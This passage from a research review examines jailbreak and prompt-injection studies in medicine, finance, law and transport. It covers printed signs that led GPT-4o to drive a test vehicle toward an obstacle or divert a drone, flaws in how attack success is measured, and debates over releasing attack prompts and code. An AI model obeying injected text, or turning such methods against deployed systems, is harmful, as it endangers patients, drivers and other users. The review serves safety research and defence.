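In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead models that control vehicles and drones. They first added the signs digitally to street scenes and tested DriveLM, a driving system that answers a chain of questions about the scene before choosing a manoeuvre. On scenes not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 2% of the time without a sign and 82% with one. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 33% to 51%. The comparison runs without signs show that the attack added only 18 percentage points to InternVL's rate.

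They then printed signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle directly in front of it, so the right decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the vehicle in front and 93% with a sign beside that vehicle. InternVL's error rates in the same three conditions were 17%, 54% and 42%.

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation described the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but the model still decided to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe to do so. This failure differs from those in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, where models often misread the scene, and it probably needs a different remedy.

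The researchers scored the model's decisions on photographs from the vehicle's camera, so the percentages are rates of wrong commands, not collisions. Their comparison photographs had no sign. A sign with an irrelevant message would have been a better control, although the message was probably responsible, given the size of the effect and GPT-4o's own explanation. In a separate flight simulation, the model's choices determined where a drone went. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the safer of two roofs, but a misleading sign diverted it to the hazardous one in 92% of runs.

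Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested printed text both in simulators and on a real ground vehicle with a camera. These are the success rates against GPT-4o as the camera's angle to the text increased:

| Setting | 0° | 20° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 92% | 92% | 74% | 61% |
| Simulated interior | 98% | 98% | 88% | 76% |
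| Real vehicle | 93% | 90% | 69% | 12% |

The simulators' estimates were reasonable up to 45° but very poor at 60°. The other five models also resisted the attack much better at 60° on the real vehicle, where it succeeded only 3% to 31% of the time. Ling and colleagues nevertheless describe the attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint.

Success against GPT-4o also fell with distance, from 93% at one metre to 36% at five, and with camera shake, from 93% on smooth floors to 30% on rough ground. A car at 50 km/h covers five metres in about a third of a second. A larger sign could be read from further away, but the experiment does not show how well one would work at road speeds.

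Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's output contained a target word, so even a model that quoted the sign to dismiss it would count as a success for the attack. Burbano and colleagues recorded whether the model chose to stop or proceed, which is a better measure because it corresponds to an action the vehicle would take.

Defending against these attacks is difficult. Ling and colleagues found that hiding all text from the model worked best, but this also removes signs that the vehicle needs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows both problems in edited street scenes. An unprotected model told to drive ahead turned right because of an advertisement, and in another scene it ignored a genuine road-closure sign and drove on. Removing all text would prevent the first mistake, but the model would then be unable to read the closure sign.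 Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports that even the most cautious of five systems in RoboSpoof, a newer robot test, could not fully resist visual tricks.

### When the sector label marks a different system

Transport makes this problem harder than it is in many other fields. A contract-review tool can treat every instruction in a contract as text to report, but a car has to obey road signs and strangers directing traffic. Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle cannot authenticate everyone on a public street, and that autonomous vehicles already struggle with workers who hold up signs. This difficulty comes from how roads work, so it would remain even if the attack were described without transport terms. Das and colleagues' requests mention vehicles, but their results might be the same without those mentions.

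A small laboratory vehicle also differs from a road car. Ling and colleagues note that models of this kind are still too slow for most safety-critical driving decisions, and that developers more often use them to describe or explain a scene. A wrong command might also have to get past a separate collision-avoidance system before anyone was hurt. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for several layers of safeguards that take the robot's surroundings into account. None of the sign experiments described here tested a production car with such layers.

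Researchers could do so on a closed track with dummy obstacles. They would drive the same route with a misleading sign, an irrelevant sign and a genuine traffic sign, and repeat it with emergency braking switched on and off. The effect of the attack would be:

P(collision | misleading sign) − P(collision | irrelevant sign)

The runs with genuine signs would show whether a defence had also made the car ignore signs it must legally obey. To test whether roads pose a special problem, the researchers could put the same model in a warehouse robot that never needs to obey a stranger's sign, and measure how much better a simple text filter works there.

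An attack on a dashboard chatbot could also have consequences specific to transport if the assistant could unlock the doors, change the route or switch off a driver aid. The attacker Das and colleagues imagined would then gain something a phone chatbot could not provide. To test this, researchers would need to name the car and count the commands it carried out, including any it should have refused while moving.

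## How well the sector studies measure, compared with the general literature

The best-known attack success rates from the four sectors are similar, but they cannot show which sector is in most danger because each study counted something different. Huang and colleagues reported 82% on medical ethics, counting any harmful information in an answer. Lee and colleagues reported 94% with injected medical advice, counting an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. Cheng and colleagues reported 95% on financial misconduct, counting a success at any point in a conversation. Das and colleagues reported 93% on one model asked about vehicles, counting a rating of 4 or 5 at the third turn.

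The general literature is an imperfect standard for judging these studies, because researchers who work on general jailbreaks also compare rates that measure different things. Several groups have recently shown how much this matters.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare two success rates. Their main analogy is a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat both figures as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients took part.

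An attack success rate is also an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model, which consists of a success criterion (which answers count as successes), a distribution of harmful requests the attacker might make, and conditions such as the attacker's access and resources. It also depends on how researchers combine several attempts at one request into a single verdict. Comparing two rates is sound if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the experiments measure them accurately.

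One published comparison fails the first condition. The paper introducing the Generation Exploitation attack reported a success rate of 89% on a version of Llama 2, against 31% for GCG, an early automated attack. GCG produced one final answer per request, while Generation Exploitation produced 392, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model selected the most promising. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

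The test requests themselves can also be flawed. Another study compared 17 attacks using 160 "harmful" requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but these include questions about how to use adult dating apps and how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Without any attack, the models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not break it in two. The other seven were borderline. The original study had presented a success rate of over 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

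Chouldechova and colleagues then put the same 160 requests, unchanged, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Repeating the requests was therefore nearly as effective as the best of the 17 attacks, which had scored 88% on that model with a slightly different judge, although the harmless requests in the set probably helped.

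The judge can also distort a comparison. If *α* is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to report is:

reported rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose an attack actually succeeds half the time on each of two models. On the first model's answers, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the reported success rate is 60%. On the second model's answers, it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, but the second appears much safer. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack.

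### Three judges and a varying number of attempts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge affects the results. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with the same 50 requests, giving 150 cases per attack. The first of their three judges was a word list that counted any answer without a stock refusal as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers.

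The third judge was a Qwen3 model that followed scoring rules published by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Under these rules, a refusal scores 0. Any other answer gets the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success. Their results for four of the attacks were:

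| Attack | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, so they pass the word list.

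Two of these attacks also appear in the sector studies. Huang and colleagues adapted DeepInception for medical ethics, and Hou and colleagues used PAIR on financial requests. A success rate for either attack means little unless the reader knows who or what judged the answers. The strictest judge may still be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge against human-labelled answers, and they used the same model to help run two of the attacks.

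They also give a formula for the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

P(success within *K*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in *K* = 90 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. The formula does not hold exactly for an attack that adapts to its failures, because its later attempts depend on the earlier ones.

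The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks better. In the original set-up, an attack that rewrites the request had up to 25 attempts on Vicuna and succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception had one attempt and succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five attempts, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

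The danger of simply repeating a request deserves more attention. When the researchers sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 100 times, the Qwen3 judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. One researcher, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep refusing.

These points apply to sector studies that allow several rounds. In Dimino and colleagues' test on financial crime, one model gave harmful answers to 53.3% of prompts in the first round and 95.9% by the fifth. If repeating a prompt gave it an independent 53.3% chance of success each time, 97.8% would have succeeded by the fifth round, so the rewriting between rounds may have achieved no more than repetition would have. But some prompts are much harder than others, so repetition alone would probably have fallen well short of 97.8%,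 and the rewriting may have helped. Sending each original prompt five times would have shown whether it did.

By the same reasoning, a 43% chance of a wrong answer in each round is enough to produce Pan and colleagues' median failure rate of 94% over up to five rounds.

### Better practice since 2024

Souly and colleagues first tried to reproduce a paper's claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent. They then assembled 313 requests that the main developers all prohibit. To make the models' answers checkable, they chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with their ratings, a word list overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and the StrongREJECT judge overrated them by 0.01.

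The researchers also found that attacks that made models more willing to answer tended to make their answers worse, which helps explain the gap. GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions fell when they disguised the questions in the same ways. A trader who tricks a chatbot into planning a fraud may therefore get a worse plan than a direct request would have produced, but none of the financial jailbreak studies measured this.

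StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is correct. This limitation matters more in medicine than in general testing, because a convincing wrong answer is the worst kind for a patient.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the irrelevant material that attacks leave in an answer. One agent splits the answer into small pieces, and another selects those relevant to the original request. Two more rate the selection for relevance and brevity, and the process repeats until the combined rating stops improving. A final agent decides whether the remaining pieces fully answer the request.

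The method agreed with 97.27% of the researchers' own hand labels on 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini, none of which contained a stock refusal. StrongREJECT agreed with 80.89%, but it identified only 25.71% of the successful attacks. The published rates imply that 73 of the 330 answers were successes, so a judge that labelled every attack a failure would have been right 77.88% of the time. One existing method had exactly that accuracy and identified no successes. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge unless the test contains a reasonable number of both successes and failures.

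The labels follow JailMeter's own definition of success, which requires a complete answer, so the test gives JailMeter an advantage over judges built to a different definition. That definition would also suit some sectors badly, because an incomplete answer about a medicine can be dangerous when what it leaves out is a warning.

In their *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 assessed attacks by success rate alone. Their own framework, Security Cube, adds measures such as an attack's stability, the resources it uses and how well it transfers to other models. It also measures whether a defence makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

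To measure stability, they generated ten attack prompts for each of 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of the outcomes. ReNeLLM, one of the attacks that Hou and colleagues used on financial requests, had the highest average success rate across ten models, at 66.6%. It was also the least stable, with a deviation of 0.44 out of a maximum of 0.5 for yes-or-no outcomes. The measure doesn't distinguish an attack that always fails from one that always works, since both have a deviation of 0, but it does show that a single run can be unreliable. Random variation will largely average out over Hou and colleagues' 1,881 requests, but it could easily affect a comparison based on Huang and colleagues' 24 dialogues.

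The most complete recent design comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. They sent every request both as it stood and in versions disguised by known attacks, and used the same judge throughout. The result for each model is its resilience gap:

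resilience gap = safe answers to plain requests (%) − safe answers to disguised requests (%)

On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A plain success rate of 18.65% would have included many unsafe answers that the models also gave without an attack. Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. The benchmark cannot yet distinguish these explanations.

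Its judge is the weakest part. In a test on answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula shows that these error rates cannot hold in the main experiment, because a judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe, however many were safe, and the benchmark reports 11% and 19%. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than most of the benchmark's own, so the judge's accuracy in the main experiment is unknown. Maple and colleagues themselves advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

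### Professional advice in the general benchmarks

The MLCommons benchmark covers privacy and non-violent crime but leaves out specialised advice on medicine, law, finance and elections. Its safety standard allows a model to answer such questions fully if it adds a disclaimer saying it is not a professional and may be wrong. Maple and colleagues reasoned that an attacker will ignore the disclaimer, so there is little point in testing whether an attack can remove it.

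That reasoning works when the user is the attacker, but not for Lee and colleagues' simulated patients, who asked honest questions while someone else tampered with their messages. Recommending thalidomide in pregnancy would be unsafe even with a disclaimer. One of the most careful general benchmarks therefore does not cover a situation that many of the medical studies examine, and this is a better argument for those studies than the novelty of their attacks.

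Jiang, Li and colleagues argue in *SceneJailEval* that a single set of criteria does not suit every harm, since factual accuracy matters in instructions for a crime but hardly at all in hate speech. Their judge therefore assigns each answer to one of 14 scenarios, then applies criteria chosen for that scenario. For professional advice, it checks whether the answer contains the necessary risk warning. It can also rate factual accuracy, but only after it has classified the answer as a jailbreak. Adapting the criteria to the sector is sensible, but this judge might never check the accuracy of a wrong dose that comes with a standard warning.

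### Twelve sector studies compared

The table applies the lessons of the general literature to 12 of the sector studies. They are a small sample, chosen to include different designs from each sector, so the totals do not describe the whole field. A dash means a feature is absent or its presence is unclear.

| Study | Requests and origin | Sector experts | Matched control | Judge checked against people | Repeated runs | Needless refusals counted | Adaptive test of a defence | Newest models |
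|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (medicine) | 24 dialogues by the researchers | — | Plain requests; bomb-making, with few details | — | — | — | No defence | GPT-5 (2025) |
| Chen and colleagues (medicine) | Over 18,000, by language models | — | Harmless requests in the same disguises | 196 of 200 agreed | — | Yes | No | 2025 or earlier |
| Sheoran and Hao (medicine) | 466 patient-style questions | — | Scripted and adaptive pressure | — | — | Yes | Partly | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) |
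| Lee and colleagues (medicine) | 12 scenarios by the researchers | Physicians rated harm | Same dialogues without injected text | — | 3 per scenario | — | No defence | GPT-5 (2025) |
| Pan and colleagues (medicine) | 100 exam questions per model, and other sets | Physicians checked questions and answers | Original questions, but not asked twice | 82–96% agreement | 3, on three models | — | No | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) |
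| Cheng and colleagues (finance) | 522, from general benchmarks and GPT-4o | Regulatory experts reviewed requests | Nine rival attacks, no plain requests | 97.5% of 200, nearly all successes | — | — | Partly | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) |
| Dimino and colleagues (finance) | 989, with experts' help | Helped write prompts | — | — | — | — | No defence | Nemotron-3-Nano (2025) |
| Hou and colleagues (finance) | 1,881, from court cases, exams and older datasets | Finance graduates checked the judge | Plain requests | 93.6% of about 300 | — | — | Unclear | GPT-5.1 (2025) |
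| Hui and colleagues (law, finance, medicine) | 2,652, by a language model from professional codes | Annotators with relevant coursework | Three professions, same method | — | — | — | No defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) |
| Heimann and colleagues (law) | 14 passages in 120 contracts | Contract-review company | Unaltered contracts; harmless passages | Not needed | — | False alarms counted | No | Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) |
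| Das and colleagues (transport) | 150, by GPT-4 | — | With and without the picture | All answers also rated by hand | — | — | No | GPT-4o-mini (2024) |
| Burbano and colleagues (transport) | Signs in street scenes, flights and vehicle tests | — | Same settings without a sign | Not needed | — | — | No defence | GPT-4o (2024) |

### Where the sector studies fall short

Few of these studies compare their sector with anything else, so they offer little evidence that the sector itself matters. The main exception is Huang and colleagues' study, which includes a bomb-making control but reports it in little detail. Hui and colleagues compared three professions with one another, but not with anything outside them.

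The MLCommons results suggest that such a comparison would need to be large. Under attack, the rate of unsafe answers ranged only from 14.8% to 22.7% across the 11 categories of harm, although the rates for plain requests varied much more. If medicine or finance differs from other subjects by a similar eight points, a study would need about 190 independent answers on each side just to bring the margin of error down to eight points. Huang and colleagues probably had about 21 answers on bomb-making. Their larger difference could still be real, because they used another attack and other models, but it would be unusual compared with those in the general benchmark.

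The checks on the judges also vary in quality. Hou and colleagues used a fairly balanced sample, but Cheng and colleagues' sample included only six failed attacks, and their judge recognised three of them. That result alone is consistent with a false positive rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. The rate can't be that high for plain refusals, since the same judge gave two of the rival attacks a success rate of 0% on Claude Sonnet 4, but it could be high for vague or evasive answers, which some attacks may produce more often than others. Cheng and colleagues checked the judge only on conversations with GPT-4o but used it to rank ten attacks on nine models, a practice that Chouldechova and colleagues warn about.

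Requests reused from a general benchmark can bring its faults into a sector study. For their finance study, Cheng and colleagues took some requests from AdvBench, which Souly and colleagues had criticised for repetition. Of its 520 requests, 24 are for bomb-making instructions. Cheng and colleagues would have had no reason to use those, but they describe expert review only for the newly written requests. Someone should still check the borrowed ones for duplicates and for questions with harmless answers.

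Only Lee and colleagues and Pan and colleagues clearly repeated whole runs. The lack of repeats matters less for the largest studies, because their averages vary little by chance. It matters most for comparisons between similar models and for results on a single category with a few dozen requests.

No study in the table clearly tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it and redesigned the attack to get past it. The attackers in Sheoran and Hao's study and in Cheng and colleagues' study responded to the model's replies, which is a partial test. Yang and colleagues came closer. The rephrasing defence they tested on medical models became less effective when the training data was poisoned with that defence in mind. Published defences that have not been tested this way are probably weaker than their results suggest.

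### Where the sector studies do better

Several sector studies use a paired control that many general papers lack. Lee and colleagues ran equal numbers of dialogues with and without the injected text, and Heimann and colleagues compared altered contracts with their originals. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this kind of control, with unmodified requests tested as many times as the attack. Neither Lee's nor Heimann's study has the problem that undermined the comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation.

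Some sector studies also need no judge, because a computer can record whether a model picks the right exam answer, whether a guard flags a contract, or whether a vehicle's software decides to stop. General jailbreak studies can seldom do this, because a request for help with a crime has no single correct answer.

Medical studies can use better graders when answers need to be judged. Pan and colleagues had two physicians grade about 200 answers in each of two tests, whereas Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers for the first 40 of their 859 labelled answers but only one for the rest. Souly and colleagues hired general labellers, who were adequate for requests that anyone could research in an hour but would not be for judging answers about a drug interaction.

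Specialists can also write better questions. Souly and colleagues point out that one earlier collection of forbidden requests contained the question "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without listing any symptoms. No model could answer it, so no judge could sensibly grade the result. Lee and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, supplied the patient's condition.

When sector studies count needless refusals, their method is often more relevant too. Security Cube assesses a defence's side effects mainly through tasks in mathematics and logic, so a filter that blocked every question about lethal doses would not lower those scores. Chen and colleagues' disguised harmless requests and Dou and colleagues' near-identical lawful questions are much harder tests of whether a defence can tell honest requests from harmful ones. Only a few of the studies in the table include such tests.

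Pan and colleagues also point out that a developer cannot train a model to memorise the answers, because their agents write new versions of each question during the test. Developers can do this with fixed general benchmarks once they are public. But two models may face different versions of a question in Pan and colleagues' test, so part of any difference in their results may come from the questions.

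The sector studies are not unusually out of date either. Most tested models from 2025, while two of the three models in Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 study date from 2023. But a model's age is only a rough guide to how it will behave. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an adaptive attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but also 95% on Qwen3-235B, which came out after Claude 3.7. A hospital or bank would learn little from the average result for models from a given year and should test the model it means to use.

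Some of the most useful sector work does not depend on a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure can happen, because one example is enough to show it. Mindgard's single example, an altered physician's summary, gave Doctronic enough reason to fix the flaw, however often the attack worked.

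## Whether releasing code and prompts helps defenders or attackers more

A hospital needs the exact prompts to test whether a published attack works on its chatbot, but someone who wants to misuse the chatbot could start from the same prompts. Researchers differ widely in what they release. Whether releasing material is sensible depends on what it contains, whether attackers could easily have produced it themselves, and whether anyone can fix the weakness it exposes.

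### Five kinds of material

Papers often cover "data and code" in a single statement, but a jailbreak study can release at least five things, and they carry different risks:

| Material | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code and prompts | Testing their own product, and retesting it after updates | Running an attack without having to design it |
| Harmful requests | Comparing models on the same questions | Usually little, since attackers know what they want to ask |
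| Successful answers | Checking the judge's verdicts | The harmful content itself, with no model needed |
| Judge | Reproducing the success rate | Picking out the attacks that work |
| Defence | Installing it and looking for faults | Practising against it |

Harmful answers from successful jailbreaks are the hardest material to justify releasing. If a paper publishes a model's workable description of how to launder money, criminals can still use it after the model is fixed. Wrong answers to honest questions are easier to justify releasing. Chang and colleagues' collection of ChatGPT's medical errors is useful to anyone who builds or checks a medical chatbot, and it seems to be of little use to criminals.

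Releasing the requests in the financial benchmarks probably reveals little to attackers, since researchers based many of them on court judgments and regulatory documents. The lawful questions that Dou and colleagues paired with violations are even safer to release. They may also be the most useful part for a bank, which needs to know how often a filter would block its honest employees.

Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model on published test prompts, or tune its answers to a published judge, and get a better score without making the model safer. AILuminate, the general safety benchmark that their jailbreak benchmark builds on, therefore divides its prompts (more than 24,000 per language) into a public practice set and a private official test.

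Publishing a defence can also help attackers. The filter that Das and colleagues proposed for vehicle chatbots blocks answers containing certain phrases, so a published list would show attackers which phrases to avoid. But security engineers normally assume that attackers will learn how a system works, and a filter that fails once people know the list is not very good. Publication at least lets other researchers discover that weakness before a company relies on the filter.

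### When publication favours defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research does more to prevent misuse than to enable it. The answer depends on whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether a good fix exists, whether anyone will work on finding it, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it. They observed that AI researchers had borrowed much of their thinking on this question from computer security, where disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, and argued against assuming the same of AI research.

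A simple calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how some of these factors interact. Suppose researchers publish an attack on day 0 and the company fixes the weakness on day *F*. Without publication, attackers would have discovered the weakness on day *T*, and the company would have fixed it on some later day, *G*. Publication then changes the number of days on which attackers can exploit the weakness by:

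*F* − (*G* − *T*)

If there were no paper, attackers might find the weakness after 90 days and the company might fix it after 365, leaving it exposed for 275 days. If the paper is published and the company fixes the weakness 30 days later, it is exposed for only those 30 days, which is 245 fewer. Telling the company before publishing can reduce exposure further, because the fix may be ready by the day the paper appears.

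If nobody can ever fix the weakness, publication only lets attackers start *T* days sooner. If attackers already know the technique, *T* is 0, and publication adds no exposure unless it delays the fix. Much of the disagreement about jailbreak papers is over which case applies.

The calculation leaves out the number of attackers, which could matter more than the number of days. A technique that a few specialists already know may become a much bigger problem when someone packages it as a program that anyone can run.

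How soon a company can fix a weakness depends on where it is. A company can correct a fault in its website, or add a filter to a model it hosts, for all users at once. Retraining a model takes longer and may not cover variations on the attack. Maple and colleagues note that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

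A published jailbreak is less useful to attackers who run their own copy of an open-weight model, because they can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it. A hospital that runs an open medical model wants to fix the weakness, and can install a new version or put a filter in front of the old one. The developer may not know that the hospital uses the model, so a public paper could be the hospital's only warning. The people endangered by weaknesses in open-weight models can therefore often fix them, but each installation has to be fixed separately.

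### What the sector researchers released

The sector studies range from tightly restricted to quite open:

| Study | Public | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (medicine) | Redacted examples | Full attack texts and logs, except for journal editors or qualified reviewers on request |
| Huang and colleagues (medicine) | Prompts, for which the paper refers to an appendix | 168 dialogues and detailed scores, available on reasonable request |
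| Chen and colleagues (medicine) | More than 18,000 harmful and harmless prompts | |
| Cheng and colleagues (finance) | Examples of attacks and answers | Some harmful text in the examples |
| Heimann and colleagues (law) | Attack passages and harmless controls | One of the two contract collections |
| Das and colleagues (transport) | A description of each step | The wording of the three-turn conversation |

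Lee and colleagues have good reason to restrict access to their injected texts, which could make a chatbot recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient. But they also argue that the main defence is detecting such texts, and the people who build detectors would benefit most from seeing them in full. The paper does not say whether a developer or a hospital's security team would count as a qualified reviewer.

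Das and colleagues left out their prompts to prevent misuse, and their paper gives no link to code or data. This probably inconveniences other researchers more than attackers. An attacker who has read the description can use any wording that works. A researcher trying to explain the percentages that do not fit a set of 150 requests would need the original prompts and results.

Huang and colleagues did almost the reverse. They published the prompts, the reusable part of the attack, in an appendix, but other researchers have to ask for the dialogues needed to check the grading. Restricting access to the dialogues is reasonable, because most contain harmful answers. But publishing the scores alone would be harmless and would show which of the paper's conflicting totals is right.

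### Attacks rebuilt from their descriptions

Withholding code protects people only if attackers cannot easily rewrite it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this with three AI agents. The first reads a paper describing an attack and plans the program, the second writes it, and the third checks it against the plan. The researchers then ran each rebuilt attack on the same model and type of test as the original paper, and compared its success rate with the one the paper reported.

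They rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, without anyone writing code by hand. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the originals. The copies were less exact than this average suggests, because large differences in both directions cancelled out. Individual attacks did up to 16 points worse or 20 points better than reported, and the average difference, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points.

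For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original researchers' code. The other eight are a better guide to what happens when researchers withhold it. Averaging the published results for each group gives:

| Material the agents had | Attacks | Average success reported | Average success when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 22 | 82% | 84% |
| Paper only | 8 | 90% | 86% |

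The attacks rebuilt from papers alone lost only about four points. Those papers may have been unusually clear, so Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks that had public code, both with and without it. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without. The code made little difference to simple attacks, but it raised the success rate of one complicated multi-turn attack by 49 points. They chose some of the five because the rebuilt versions had outperformed the originals by the widest margins, so code may help less with a typical attack.

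Withholding code can therefore make copies of an attack less effective, especially if the attack is complicated. It would not stop many attackers, since most can try again when an attack fails, and a 66.5% success rate is more than enough for someone who needs one answer.

These results provide much less evidence about the effect of withholding prompts. The planning agent copies any prompt templates it finds in a paper word for word, so a paper that prints its prompts gives away much of the attack. Lee and colleagues withheld their full attack texts, but Fang and colleagues did not test how well an agent could reconstruct omitted text. Fang and colleagues also considered only attacks whose papers reported results on one of two general benchmarks. Nobody seems to have tried the same experiment with a sector study.

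The agents ran on commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies could try to detect or refuse requests to turn a jailbreak paper into a program, but refusals would also block security teams with good reasons for asking. Fang and colleagues released the code for their system. They acknowledge that it could make misuse easier and call for responsible release practices, but do not say what those should be.

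### Old techniques and new material

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for openness in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. They studied attacks that change the form of a request but keep its meaning, for instance by spreading it over several messages or images, and they released their code and data. They argue that people can already get around safeguards with existing jailbreaks, fine-tuning or "uncensored" models, which do not refuse harmful requests, and their own attacks were no more powerful than these. They also thought it better to expose such weaknesses before models could cause extreme harm.

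Broomfield and colleagues also built a defence. They had noticed that models often refused a plainly written request but accepted the same request in an unusual form, so their filter has a model rewrite each prompt in plain English and checks whether the model would refuse the new version. On two kinds of image attack that had worked well against GPT-4o, the filter cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, let through 7% of the attacks but blocked 42% of the harmless prompts. Broomfield and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker who knew about the rewriting, but other researchers can run one because the code is public.

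Whether existing alternatives make a new release harmless depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for advice on tax evasion can ask an uncensored model, so a new way past ChatGPT's refusals gives them at most a better answer. Someone who wants a patient's chatbot to recommend the wrong drug, or the other side's software to misreport a contract, needs that particular system to fail, and an uncensored model could only help write the attack. Ready-made attack texts are more useful to the second kind of attacker, which makes Lee and colleagues' caution easier to defend than Das and colleagues'.

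By the same reasoning, Heimann and colleagues took a risk in publishing their contract passages, because a dishonest negotiator could paste one into a draft. The release should still help defenders more, because developers need examples to improve the small guard models that missed these passages. A larger model detected them well, so a fix is possible.

An old attack adapted to one sector may work where the original no longer does, which also weakens the argument for openness. DeepInception never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4 with Cheng and colleagues' financial requests, but Huang and colleagues' medical ethics version succeeded on that model in 38% of dialogues. Huang and colleagues' much looser definition of success, or the difference in subject, may explain some or all of the gap. But if the new scenes and professional roles explain even part of it, an attacker gains something from them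 that the original attack lacked.

Opponents of release also worry that sector-specific material makes fraud or abuse easier. A file of several hundred professionally worded requests could teach a beginner the compliance vocabulary that an experienced fraudster already knows. This worry is plausible, but we don't know how much effort the file would save because none of the financial jailbreak studies tested whether the models' advice worked.

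### Release practices for hacking agents

The best count of what researchers release comes from a related field. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that try to break into computer systems by themselves. Companies use such agents to test their own defences, but a criminal could point the same agent at someone else's network. The papers date from 2023 to 2026 and divide as follows:

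| What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|
| Source code published | 21 |
| Attack prompts published, but not the code | 6 |
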